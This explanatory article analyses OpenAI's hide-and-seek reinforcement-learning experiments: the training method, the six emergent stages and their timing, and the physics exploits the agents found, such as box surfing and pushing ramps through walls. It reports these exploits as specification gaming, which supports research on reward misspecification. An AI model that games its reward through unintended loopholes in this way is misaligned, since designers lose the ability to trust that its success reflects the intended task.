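# How physics exploits emerged in stages in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments

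## The game, the agents and how they were trained

In September 2019, OpenAI published a study in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times. The agents first moved at random, then developed as many as six strategies in succession, from simple chasing to building shelters and using ramps to climb over walls. In the fifth, a seeker climbed onto a box and rode it across the arena, a move the researchers named box surfing. Box surfing relied on a feature of the simulation that the designers had not foreseen and appeared only after about 380 million games.

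The hide-and-seek experiments are relevant to two claims about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The first is that a rare discovery, once made, quickly comes to dominate an agent's behaviour. The second is that competition between agents produces behaviour that other ways of exploring miss. Both claims are hard to understand without knowing how the game and the training worked.

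In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether competition alone could push agents to learn skills such as tool use, without anyone designing a lesson for each skill. They were not studying safety. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. Quanta Magazine's November 2019 article *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* similarly described the aim as observing how an arms race between hiders and seekers would lead the agents to find and use tools.

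Earlier that year, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had described a bottleneck they called the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. An agent's training tasks limit its abilities, so better agents need more and richer tasks, which people have to build by hand. Agents that set each other new problems would reduce that labour.

### Rules and reward

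Each game takes place in a simulated physical arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and immovable walls. One to three hiders face one to three seekers. The program generates the walls at random, so a memorised hiding place is of little use. Each complete game, called an episode, lasts 240 timesteps. The seekers cannot move during the preparation phase, which is the first 40% of the episode (96 timesteps), so the hiders have time to run off or rearrange the objects.

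During preparation every agent receives a reward of zero. In each of the remaining 144 timesteps, every hider receives +1 and every seeker −1 if no seeker can see any hider. If a seeker can see even one hider, every hider receives −1 and every seeker +1, and seeing more hiders does not change the reward. Leaving penalties aside, an agent's total for a game lies between −144 and +144.

The game has one penalty, meant to keep the agents in a reasonable space. An agent that goes outside a square 18 metres on a side receives −10, ten times the most it can gain or lose in a single timestep of ordinary play.

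The reward scheme doesn't refer to boxes or ramps. A hider gets no reward for dragging a box into a doorway during preparation. The box helps only later, if it blocks a seeker's view or path. OpenAI stressed in its account of the project that the agents had "no explicit incentives" to interact with objects or to explore. Any tool-using strategy could therefore spread during training only through its effect on how often seekers saw hiders.

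### What the agents could do and observe

An agent is a round body that can move, grab and lock, and it can combine these actions in a single timestep. It moves by applying a force parallel to the floor and a turning force about its own vertical axis. Grabbing attaches it to the nearest object for as long as the action stays on. Locking fixes an object in place. Both teams can lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The simulator applies the moving force to the agent's body whether or not that body is touching the floor, so the force still acts on a seeker standing on a box.

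Each agent receives numerical data rather than images. The data include its own position and velocity, and the position, velocity and size of anything in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Thirty range sensors spaced around its body also measure the distance to nearby surfaces.

The agent's policy is a neural network that turns these observations into probabilities over the possible actions. The program then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. This random draw is the main source of new behaviour, since a move that no agent has yet made can occur only if the policy still gives it some probability.

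OpenAI built the policy around an attention mechanism, related to those in language models, that weighs the objects in view against one another regardless of the order in which they are listed. Each agent also has a memory that carries over from one timestep to the next. In the reported experiments, all hiders and seekers shared the same network weights, but each acted on its own observations and memory.

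Training used a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward an agent will collect from the current moment on. Unlike the policy, the critic receives the complete state of the arena, including everything the walls hide from the agent. The agents can't use this extra information during a game, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions. It is used only afterwards, to estimate how good those actions were.

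### Learning by policy gradient

The agents learned by a policy-gradient method, without being shown correct moves. Roughly, the current policy plays a large number of games, and the algorithm estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than usual for that situation. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make actions with better-than-usual results more likely and the rest less likely. The adjusted policy plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

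What the method tries to maximise is the expected sum of discounted rewards. In the notation that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use for games with several agents, the goal of agent $i$ is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent $i$ at timestep $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the ways the game might go. In hide-and-seek the sum stops when the episode ends.

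The direction of each adjustment comes from a formula that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common form of the policy gradient. In a shortened notation it reads:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that a policy with those weights gives to the action the agent took at timestep $t$. In hide-and-seek, this probability depends on the agent's own observations and memory rather than the full situation. $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the weights increases the quantity after it fastest, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the recorded timesteps. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula multiplies the change that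 would make an action more likely by a measure of how good the action was.

The second factor, $\hat{A}_t$, is the estimated advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average action in the same situation. A hider in a sealed shelter collects +1 per timestep whatever it does, so crediting its actions with the raw reward would teach it little. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the reward removes most of this noise.

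The hide-and-seek team computed advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the critic's error at each timestep,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at timestep $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction for it. It then adds up the present error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

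The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose a seeker stands outside a closed shelter and the critic predicts a future total of −50. The seeker pushes a ramp against the wall. It still sees nobody, so the reward for that timestep is −1, but the critic's prediction for the new situation is −20. With a discount of 0.998, the error is −1 − 19.96 + 50, or about +29. The push gets a large positive mark although the immediate reward was negative. This works only if the critic has already learned roughly what a ramp against a wall is worth, and it can learn this only from games in which a seeker went on to climb such a ramp.

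### The PPO objective and its settings

OpenAI trained the hide-and-seek agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Simulating games takes a lot of computation, and PPO was designed to allow many adjustment steps on the same batch of games. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates", so PPO limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from the version that played the games. OpenAI had already used PPO and the same training infrastructure for its Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five, and its robotic hand, Dactyl.

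PPO compares the new policy with the old one through a ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the data-collecting policy, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, gave to the action; the numerator is the probability under the weights now in training. A ratio of 1 means no change. The algorithm maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

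"clip" raises any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ and lowers any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and "min" takes the smaller of the two products.

If an action has a positive advantage and the old policy gave it a probability of 0.10, then with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the objective rises as the new policy makes the action more likely, until the probability reaches 0.12. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the action contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls, until it reaches 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors. If some other adjustment has made a good action less likely, the full gradient still acts to raise its probability.

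Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability past a set limit, but doesn't prevent it. All actions depend on the same weights, so a step that favours one action can still push another past its limit. The limit applies to the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so an action with a tiny probability gains only a tiny amount from each batch. This is part of why a rare success can take so long to spread.

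Schulman and colleagues tested several variants of the algorithm, with and without clipping, on seven simulated robotics tasks. They ran each variant three times on each task and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, the highest of all the settings they tried, and the hide-and-seek team used the same value of $\varepsilon$.

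A further term rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, as measured by its entropy $S$. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. The policy's full objective is $L^{\text{CLIP}} + c\,S$, where $c$ is the entropy coefficient. The critic learns at the same time by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns estimated from play.

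Baker and colleagues list the settings they used, among them:

| Setting | Value | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | Change in an action's probability that the objective still rewards |
| Entropy coefficient $c$ | 0.01 | Strength of the bonus for random behaviour |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.998 | Weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones |
| GAE parameter $\lambda$ | 0.95 | How far a later surprise counts directly towards an earlier action |
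| Buffer | 320,000 chunks of 10 timesteps | Amount of recent play available for updates |
| Reuse | at most 4 times per chunk | How long a piece of play can influence the policy |

The discount is mild enough that a reward on the last timestep of a game still counts for about 62% of its full value at the first timestep, so a hider's work during preparation can in principle earn credit for the whole rest of the game. The direct credit in the GAE formula fades much faster, because $\gamma\lambda$ is about 0.948 and the weight on a later error halves roughly every 13 timesteps. For longer chains of actions, credit has to reach the early steps through the critic, which must learn that the intermediate situations are valuable.

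The buffer holds 3.2 million timesteps, or about 13,300 complete episodes, a very small part of a run that lasted hundreds of millions of games. Each chunk is used at most four times and then discarded. Learning is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns only from games played by itself or a very recent version of itself. Lambert contrasts policy-gradient methods, such as the one used here, with methods that use a replay buffer, a long archive of past experience that the algorithm returns to. When hide-and-seek agents discovered a trick, the game in which they did so had only a brief chance to affect the weights. If that did not make similar games more likely, the agents had to stumble on the trick again.

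Agents discover a behaviour when they first perform it by chance and receive a reward. Training then amplifies the behaviour by making it more frequent. Researchers notice a new strategy during this amplification, which may be long after it first occurred.

None of these methods was new in 2019, and some outsiders criticized the study for that. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here" after the successes in Dota and StarCraft. For studying exploits, familiar methods are an advantage, because the agents' behavior came from a widely used algorithm and not from one designed to find loopholes.

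### Self-play, autocurricula and intrinsic motivation

The opponents in hide-and-seek were also learning, because the agents trained by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. Leibo and colleagues describe the main advantage of self-play as an opponent that is always about the right strength, neither far too strong to beat nor too weak to learn from. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon showed the value of this in the 1990s, and the Go program AlphaGo did so again two decades later.

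The advantage of an action also changes during self-play. Zhang and colleagues point out that, to any one agent, the environment appears to change as the others change their behaviour. Running behind a wall may beat a seeker that wanders about but fail against one that has learned to look round corners.

When such shifts push each side in turn to learn something new, they create an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that interacting learners generate for themselves. Leibo and colleagues, who introduced the term, illustrate it with a solitary version of Go. A single player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible soon discovers that lining the edge is best, and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for thousands of years.

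Leibo and colleagues also explain how agents come to try new things without being told to explore. An agent that takes the actions it currently estimates will earn the most reward still ends up in unfamiliar situations, because its opponents keep changing which actions earn reward. They call this "exploration by exploitation". (In reinforcement learning, exploitation means acting on what one has already learned, and is unrelated to software exploits.) They add that progress is not guaranteed. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same strategies forever, and an agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy may have to face it again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually keep a varied set of older opponents in training.

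Each of the six successive strategies in hide-and-seek counts as a stage. Plateaus, long stretches of training in which no new strategy appears, separate the stages. The reward curve doesn't reliably show these plateaus, because a gain for one team is a loss for the other. OpenAI warned that reward alone can leave it unclear whether both sides are improving evenly or have stagnated. A single run also can't establish when a stage will arrive, so researchers repeat training with different seeds, which change only the random numbers used, to find out how much of the timing is due to chance.

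Competition is one of several ways to get varied behaviour from agents without describing the behaviour in advance. The main alternative in the 2019 study was intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for novelty or surprise instead of success at a task. One simple form counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for rarely visited ones. If a state includes only the positions of the boxes, the agent is rewarded for moving boxes to new places, whereas almost any change can count as new if the state includes everything the agent observes. In another form, the reward is a model's error in predicting what will happen next.

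### Tool use, exploits and badly specified rewards

Accounts of hide-and-seek often fail to distinguish three kinds of behaviour that have different causes. The simplest is intended tool use. The designers put movable boxes and lockable ramps in the arena for agents to use, and the purpose of the experiment was for agents to discover such uses themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, the designers had predicted that the agents would build forts. The first four strategies impressed the team but did not surprise them.

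An exploit earns the stated reward through a feature or flaw of the simulated world that the designers did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Box surfing is another exploit. The seekers found that they could keep moving a box after climbing onto it, which no one at OpenAI had expected, and they used this to look over walls.

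A badly specified reward may encourage the wrong behavior even when the simulated world works exactly as planned. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent received points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled through the same blocks and never finished the race.

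In the case of box surfing, the designers had misjudged the physics, not the reward. Seekers earned reward for seeing hiders, and a seeker surfing on a box did see them.

The boundary between a misspecified task and a simulator bug is not firm. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so a simulator bug also counts as a misspecification, since the designer has made a false assumption about how the simulated world behaves. They also concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from AlphaGo's Move 37 to the flipped Lego block, with no objective way to tell the welcome ones from the rest. Whether a solution is welcome depends largely on what the designers wanted. Sliding is a failure for someone who needs a robot that walks, but an exploit is a good sign for researchers who want to know how inventive a learning algorithm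 can be. Baker and colleagues were much closer to the second position.

PPO does not distinguish between an ordinary strategy, such as climbing a ramp, and a physics exploit, such as surfing on a box. In both cases it receives a sequence of actions after which a seeker's rewards changed from −1 to +1, and it raises the probability of those actions by the same rule.

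## The training record: six strategies and when they appeared

OpenAI's published training curves for hide-and-seek cover three runs of about 500 million episodes each, which differ only in their random seeds. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* divides this training into six stages and, for most of them, gives the approximate number of episodes before the stage began.

### The six stages

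In the first stage, seekers learned to chase and hiders learned to run away, both crudely. Quanta Magazine describes this as a phase before tool use. Running protects a hider only briefly, because a seeker can follow it around a fixed wall.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. They often worked separately, each bringing its own box to the site. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* adds that hiders passed boxes to one another to block the exits faster. Seekers couldn't unlock the hiders' boxes, so chasing faster didn't help against a closed fort, and they needed a way over the wall.

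Ramp use appeared after another 75 million episodes, at about 100 million in total. Seekers learned to push one of the arena's two ramps up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. Hiders in a finished fort now lost games they would have won earlier.

The hiders responded with ramp defence after only 10 million more episodes. Before building their fort, they pushed the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the building site, and locked them there. Quanta Magazine and Engadget also describe hiders who took a ramp into the shelter with them. Both versions reused skills the hiders had already practised on boxes, which were moving an object and sometimes locking it. Seekers cannot move a locked ramp to the fort, but they can still climb it where it stands.

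According to Quanta Magazine, Baker and colleagues suspected that ramp defence was the last stage, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. The published list of stages shows no new strategy for the next 200 million episodes. If OpenAI had stopped training at 300 million episodes, almost three times what the agents needed for ramp defence, it would have reported four strategies and no box surfing.

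At about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. They could no longer move the ramp itself to the shelter, but the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. Benson's article for the news site Inverse, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, quotes the project's lead researcher, Bowen Baker, as saying that this technique, called box surfing, was probably the team's biggest surprise.

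Surf defence was the final stage. The hiders learned to lock every unused box before building their shelter, so the seekers had no box to bring to a ramp. This took much more work than ramp defence, because an arena had two ramps but three to nine boxes, and the preparation phase was still only 96 timesteps long. Teams of two hiders locked only 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three only 36% more.

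### Dates and intervals

The table below puts the stages on one timeline. The hours are estimates based on a training speed of 3.9 million episodes per hour.

| Stage | Side that changed | Total episodes | Episodes since previous stage | Hours since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | – | – |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million | 25 million | 6 |
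| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million | 19 |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million | 3 |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 270 million | 69 |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million | 78 million | 20 |

Baker and colleagues report that their default setup took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. That training speed agrees with what Baker told Benson, that the agents played nearly 500 million games within five days, or a little over 4 million an hour, with about 4,000 games running at once.

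The wait for box surfing was by far the longest, at about 270 million episodes. That was 71% of all training until box surfing appeared, and 27 times as long as the hiders took to counter ramps. The agents had gone through four stages in roughly the first day, but the seekers then went almost three days without a new strategy.

In both exchanges the hiders adapted faster than the seekers. The seekers took 75 million episodes to get past forts, and the hiders countered ramps in 10 million. The seekers then took 270 million to get past ramp defence, and the hiders countered surfing in roughly 78 million. The hiders were probably faster because they could build on what they already did in every game, while a seeker had to complete a whole chain of unfamiliar actions before it saw a hider. The hiders may have taken much longer to counter surfing than ramps because they had more objects to lock.

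The date of surf defence is less certain than the others. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* marks the stage on graphs that end at 500 million episodes but gives no number for it in the text. The figure of 458 million comes from Quanta Magazine, which interviewed members of the team but doesn't give a source for it. Quanta also dates box surfing slightly later than the paper does, at almost 390 million episodes. By Quanta's dates, the hiders took about 70 million episodes to respond to surfing, rather than 78 million.

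Other press accounts differ more from the paper. Engadget puts ramp use at 75 million episodes and ramp defence at about 85 million, apparently because it read the paper's intervals as totals and left out the first 25 million. The Batch newsletter's item *Ready or Not* puts fort building at 22 million, close to the paper's figure, but box surfing at around 450 million. That is 70 million episodes later than in the paper and close to Quanta Magazine's figure for surf defence, so the newsletter may have confused the two stages. Neither account gives a reason to depart from OpenAI's numbers.

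The paper gives two figures for when ramp defence appeared. The stages it describes add up to about 110 million episodes. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues varied the scale of training and measured how long agents took to reach ramp defence, which was 132.3 million episodes with the default settings. The paper does not explain the difference. The two figures may come from different runs, or the experiment may have used a stricter test for reaching the stage.

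The choice of date for ramp defence hardly affects the length of the long plateau. Counted from 132.3 million episodes, the wait for box surfing was about 248 million episodes, or 65% of training up to that point. The choice matters more for the short interval between ramp use and ramp defence. If ramp use began at 100 million episodes and ramp defence at 132.3 million, the hiders needed 32 million episodes rather than 10 million. The 10 million figure is still the better estimate, though a rough one, because two dates from the same set of runs are probably a better guide to an interval than dates from separate experiments. Even if the hiders needed 32 million episodes, the wait for box surfing was nearly eight times as long.

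Even the hiders' quickest adaptation took thousands of small changes to the policy and far more games than a person could play. Ten million episodes contain 2.4 billion timesteps, enough to fill the training buffer 750 times.

### Reward as a measure of progress

One of OpenAI's graphs plots reward against the number of episodes, with a solid line for the average of the three runs and a dotted line for each run. The graph is a poor record of learning, because one team's gain is the other's loss.

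Leaving aside the penalty for going out of bounds, suppose that all the hiders are out of sight for a share $q$ of the 144 scored timesteps. Each hider's total for the episode is then

$$144\,(2q - 1),$$

and each seeker's total is the same number with the opposite sign. If the hiders stay out of sight half the time, both sides score zero. They score zero when the hiders run from clumsy seekers, and they could score zero again 300 million episodes later, when the hiders build forts and the seekers climb into half of them. A flat line can therefore mean that neither side is learning or that both are learning at the same rate. A rising line for one team means only that it has gained on the other.

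In the last stage, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered surf defence, as Baker and colleagues note. The reward alone therefore doesn't show that the hiders had learned anything useful, although they had just developed the most laborious strategy in the sequence. Baker and colleagues attribute the decline to teams of one or two hiders, which often run out of time before they have locked all the boxes. The seekers may also have still been getting better at surfing, or surfing more often, faster than the hiders could improve their defence. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the reward curve alone.

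OpenAI considered rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill, which estimate a player's strength from its match results. Matches between the current policy and its earlier versions can reveal progress that doesn't show in the reward. If today's seekers beat last week's hiders more often than last week's seekers did, they have improved, whatever their current reward. However, a rating doesn't distinguish a new strategy from better execution of an old one. Seekers could gain the same number of points by climbing ramps more skilfully or by starting to surf.

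### Movement and locking of objects

Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies by measuring what happened to the boxes and ramps. A second set of graphs, again averaged over three seeds, shows the greatest distance any box moved in an episode, the greatest distance any ramp moved, and how many boxes and ramps the agents had locked. The team took each measurement separately for the preparation phase, when only the hiders can act.

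Several stages show up in these numbers. As the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved further in the main phase. Surf defence coincided with more boxes being locked during preparation. Box surfing left the weakest trace, and the paper reports only "a slight increase" in how far boxes moved during the main phase.

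None of these measurements is enough on its own to identify a strategy. OpenAI points out that total movement doesn't show direction. A seeker that pushes a ramp five metres towards a fort and a hider that pushes it five metres away produce the same number, and only the phase of the game suggests which of them did it. The number of boxes locked in preparation rises both when hiders build forts and when they defend against surfing. The names of the stages therefore depend partly on people watching recorded games. Baker and colleagues warn that judging progress by observation will become impractical as environments grow.

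The paper also doesn't state a rule for when a stage begins. A figure such as 380 million episodes could mark when someone first noticed surfing, when the curves started to move, or when surfing had become routine. These points could be tens of millions of episodes apart.

### How quickly box surfing spread

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Baker compared a newly learned skill to a mutation: "It's a beneficial mutation, and they keep it." This fits the common reading of the case, in which a lucky discovery ends a long plateau and soon takes over the agents' behaviour. Biologists can check such an account of a real mutation by counting how many individuals carry it in each generation. The equivalent for box surfing would be to track the share of episodes in which a seeker surfs as training progresses. Baker and colleagues do not report this share for any point in training.

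Box movement is a poor substitute. Let $f$ be the share of episodes with surfing, $m_1$ the average of the greatest box movement in those episodes and $m_0$ the average in all the others. If nothing else changes, the arrival of surfing raises the overall average by

$$f\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

The graph shows only this product. For example, the average would rise by 0.3 metres if seekers surfed in 10% of episodes and surfing added 3 metres to the greatest movement. It would rise by the same amount if they surfed in 60% of episodes and surfing added half a metre, which is possible if agents were already dragging boxes a long way in most games. The slight increase in the published curve is therefore compatible with surfing being either an occasional trick or the seekers' normal way of playing.

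Averaging over seeds can also make an abrupt change look gradual. If surfing took over abruptly at 350 million episodes in one run, 380 million in another and 410 million in the third, the average would climb in three small steps over 60 million episodes. The dotted lines for the individual runs reduce this problem, but three runs are too few to show how much the timing normally varies.

The start of the process is just as unclear. The 270 million episodes before box surfing include both the time until a seeker first surfed by chance and the time the behaviour then took to become noticeable. It may be that no seeker surfed until 370 million episodes, and the behaviour spread within the next 10 million. Or a seeker may have first surfed at 150 million, with seekers surfing occasionally for more than 200 million episodes before the behaviour became common. The paper would report the same date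 in both cases, but surfing would have become dominant quickly only in the first.

The first history, in which the plateau was purely a wait for the first accident, requires accidental surfing to have been extremely rare. If its chance had been one in a million per episode throughout the plateau, surfing would have occurred about 270 times in each run before anyone reported it. For a run to be more likely than not to contain no surfing during those 270 million episodes, the chance had to be below about one in 390 million. These numbers are only a guide, because the real probability surely changed as the agents learned. But if the chance was closer to one in a million, surfing happened many times without spreading.

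The hiders' response provides some indirect evidence about the later part of the process. Locking spare boxes uses up preparation time that a hider could spend on its fort, so it pays only if seekers surf often enough. If surfing occurs in a share $f$ of episodes and costs the hiders an amount $L$ each time, and if locking the boxes prevents that loss but costs an amount $C$ in every episode, the defence is worthwhile when

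$$fL > C.$$

If each surfed episode reduced the hiders' score by 100 points and locking reduced it by 5, locking would help them only if surfing occurred in more than 5% of episodes. OpenAI published neither quantity. But the hiders learned the defence by about 458 million episodes, so surfing had probably become fairly common by then. The time from surfing's reported appearance to its regular use was therefore probably at most about 70 to 80 million episodes, and could have been much shorter. That limit is about as long as the seekers took to learn to use ramps, so it only weakly supports the idea that surfing took over quickly.

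The same reasoning gives a much tighter result for ramps. Hiders had little reason to spend preparation time removing ramps until seekers were regularly climbing them. Ramp defence followed ramp use by about 10 million episodes, so seekers must have gone from first noticeable ramp use to frequent use within that time, or within about 32 million episodes if the later date for ramp defence is used. This is the best evidence of rapid spread in the original experiment, though it concerns an intended use of a tool rather than an exploit. Ramp defence is also the only strategy described as learned "quickly" in the paper's summary of the stages.

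The hiders' reward was still falling near the end of training, which is a reason to doubt that box surfing had reached a stable share of games. The fall continued after surf defence appeared, at least 70 million episodes after the seekers learned to surf. If surfing had stabilised soon after 380 million episodes, something else must have kept lowering the hiders' reward. Counting the episodes in which a seeker moves while standing on a box would show whether surfing was still becoming more common. Others can make this count in new runs, because the simulator computes the position of every agent and box at every timestep and OpenAI released the environment's code.

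## The exploits one by one: what the agents did and why it worked

OpenAI described four exploits when it published the hide-and-seek work. Seekers surfed on boxes and launched themselves into the air from ramps, while hiders pushed ramps out of the arena or ran away from it themselves. OpenAI's post gives each exploit only a short caption, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced all four captions. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* explains box surfing more fully and attributes the exploits to "small inaccuracies in the design" of the environment. Most other details come from press interviews with the team and a 2026 collection of AI anecdotes.

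### Box surfing

A surfing seeker needs a locked ramp to get onto its box because, according to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without one. Once on top, the seeker grabs the box and moves towards the shelter, and the box slides along with it. From there it can see over the walls, which is enough to earn reward even if it never jumps in.

A real person could not do the last step. Someone standing on a crate can push against it, but the crate pushes back equally hard, so the two forces cancel and the pair goes nowhere. In the simulator, the moving action applies a force $F$ to the agent without anything pushing back. If the agent has mass $m_a$ and holds a box of mass $m_b$, the two accelerate together at

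$$a = \frac{F}{m_a + m_b} - \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between box and floor and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. They start to move if the first term is larger than the second. For the person on the crate, the first term is zero.

The designers needed agents that could move and drag boxes, and the force and the grab were simple ways to provide these abilities. Surfing was possible because the force kept working when an agent left the floor and because an agent could grab the object it was standing on. Changing either rule would have stopped it. OpenAI left both rules in place in the published runs, so the hiders had to learn a defence.

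Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) misleadingly describes the seekers as using momentum to surf. Momentum would carry a box only until friction stopped it. The force from a seeker's movement action lasts as long as the seeker keeps choosing to move and can act in any horizontal direction, so the seeker can steer the box to the shelter.

### Ramp launching

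The seekers' other exploit was to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to OpenAI's caption as given by Packt Hub. Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, changed "the right angle" to "a right angle", which wrongly suggests that the trick needs an angle of 90 degrees. OpenAI did not explain what caused the launch or report a fix.

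Agents have no jump action, and their moving force is parallel to the floor. Any upward speed must therefore come from contact with another surface. Ordinary physics allows some of this, as when a cyclist rides off the end of a ramp. Suppose a seeker of mass $m$ reaches a fixed ramp at speed $v$ and keeps pushing with force $F$ over a horizontal distance $d$. Even without friction, it can rise by at most

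$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g} + \frac{Fd}{mg}.$$

A launch within this limit could be ordinary ramp use at high speed. A higher launch would mean that the simulator had added energy, which can happen when two bodies overlap and the simulator pushes them apart too hard. OpenAI did not publish heights or speeds. It listed the launch among behaviours that exploit the environment or the physics engine, but it is uncertain whether the launch depended on a physics flaw.

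### Ramp removal

Hiders found that they could push a ramp through the arena wall. Synced, which interviewed Baker and his co-author Yi Wu, reports that a ramp pushed against the walls at a corner would pass through them and disappear. Benson describes the same trick as pushing ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

OpenAI's caption attributes this to "contact physics", the part of a simulator that calculates what happens when objects touch. The game runs on a physics engine called MuJoCo, which advances the simulation in small time steps and lets touching objects overlap slightly before pushing them apart. In such simulators, an object pressed hard enough into a thin wall can sink so far that the engine pushes it out on the other side. A corner makes this more likely because two walls push on the object in different directions. OpenAI did not publish a diagnosis, but this is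 a common way for simulated objects to pass through walls.

Removing a ramp was a better defence than locking it, because without ramps seekers couldn't climb into a fort or onto a box. It probably took little extra effort, since hiders were already taking ramps to the edge of the play area to lock them. Hiders who reliably removed both ramps would have prevented surfing. Seekers did learn to surf in the published runs, so hiders can't have been removing ramps reliably there. The designers may have fixed most of the flaw by then, or the trick may have been hard to repeat.

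Wu told Synced that the team watched the agents play, noticed the strange behaviour and then tried "to fix the physics". Neither Wu nor Baker reported how well the fix worked. In a simpler version of the arena, the quadrant environment, the designers also penalised agents for taking objects outside the play area. Such a penalty removes the incentive to take ramps out, even if the wall still lets them through.

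### Endless running

Endless running appeared in early builds of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first arenas had no boundaries. Hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward, away from the seekers, using the wall as a screen. They probably ran backward because agents hold objects in front of them, so a hider has to face the seekers to keep the wall in between.

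The preparation phase gave the hiders a large advantage. If a hider runs at speed $v_h$ for all 240 timesteps and a seeker follows at speed $v_s$ for the last 144, the seeker can catch up only if

$$144\,v_s \ge 240\,v_h.$$

A hider that keeps more than 60% of the seeker's speed while dragging its screen will stay ahead until the game ends, even if both start from the same point. The hider still needs the screen because a seeker only has to see the hider to earn reward.

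Accounts of this exploit differ. OpenAI's caption describes hiders running with a box, not a wall, and the walls in the published game are immovable. Early builds may have had movable walls, or the "wall" may have been a long box. The caption also says hiders learned the trick only "in rare cases", whereas Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win. Both could be true if few training runs produced the behaviour but it almost never failed once learned. In Doyle's version, agents without a penalty ran endlessly and only sometimes took a box with them.

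Baker told Synced that hiders tried to escape the game area until the researchers added a penalty. Baker and colleagues describe a fixed penalty of 10. If it applies at each timestep outside and comes on top of the normal reward, a hider that escapes unseen loses 9 per timestep instead of gaining 1. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers also built outer walls and that the penalty depended on how far an agent had gone, but Baker and colleagues are the better source on the penalty because they are describing their own reward.

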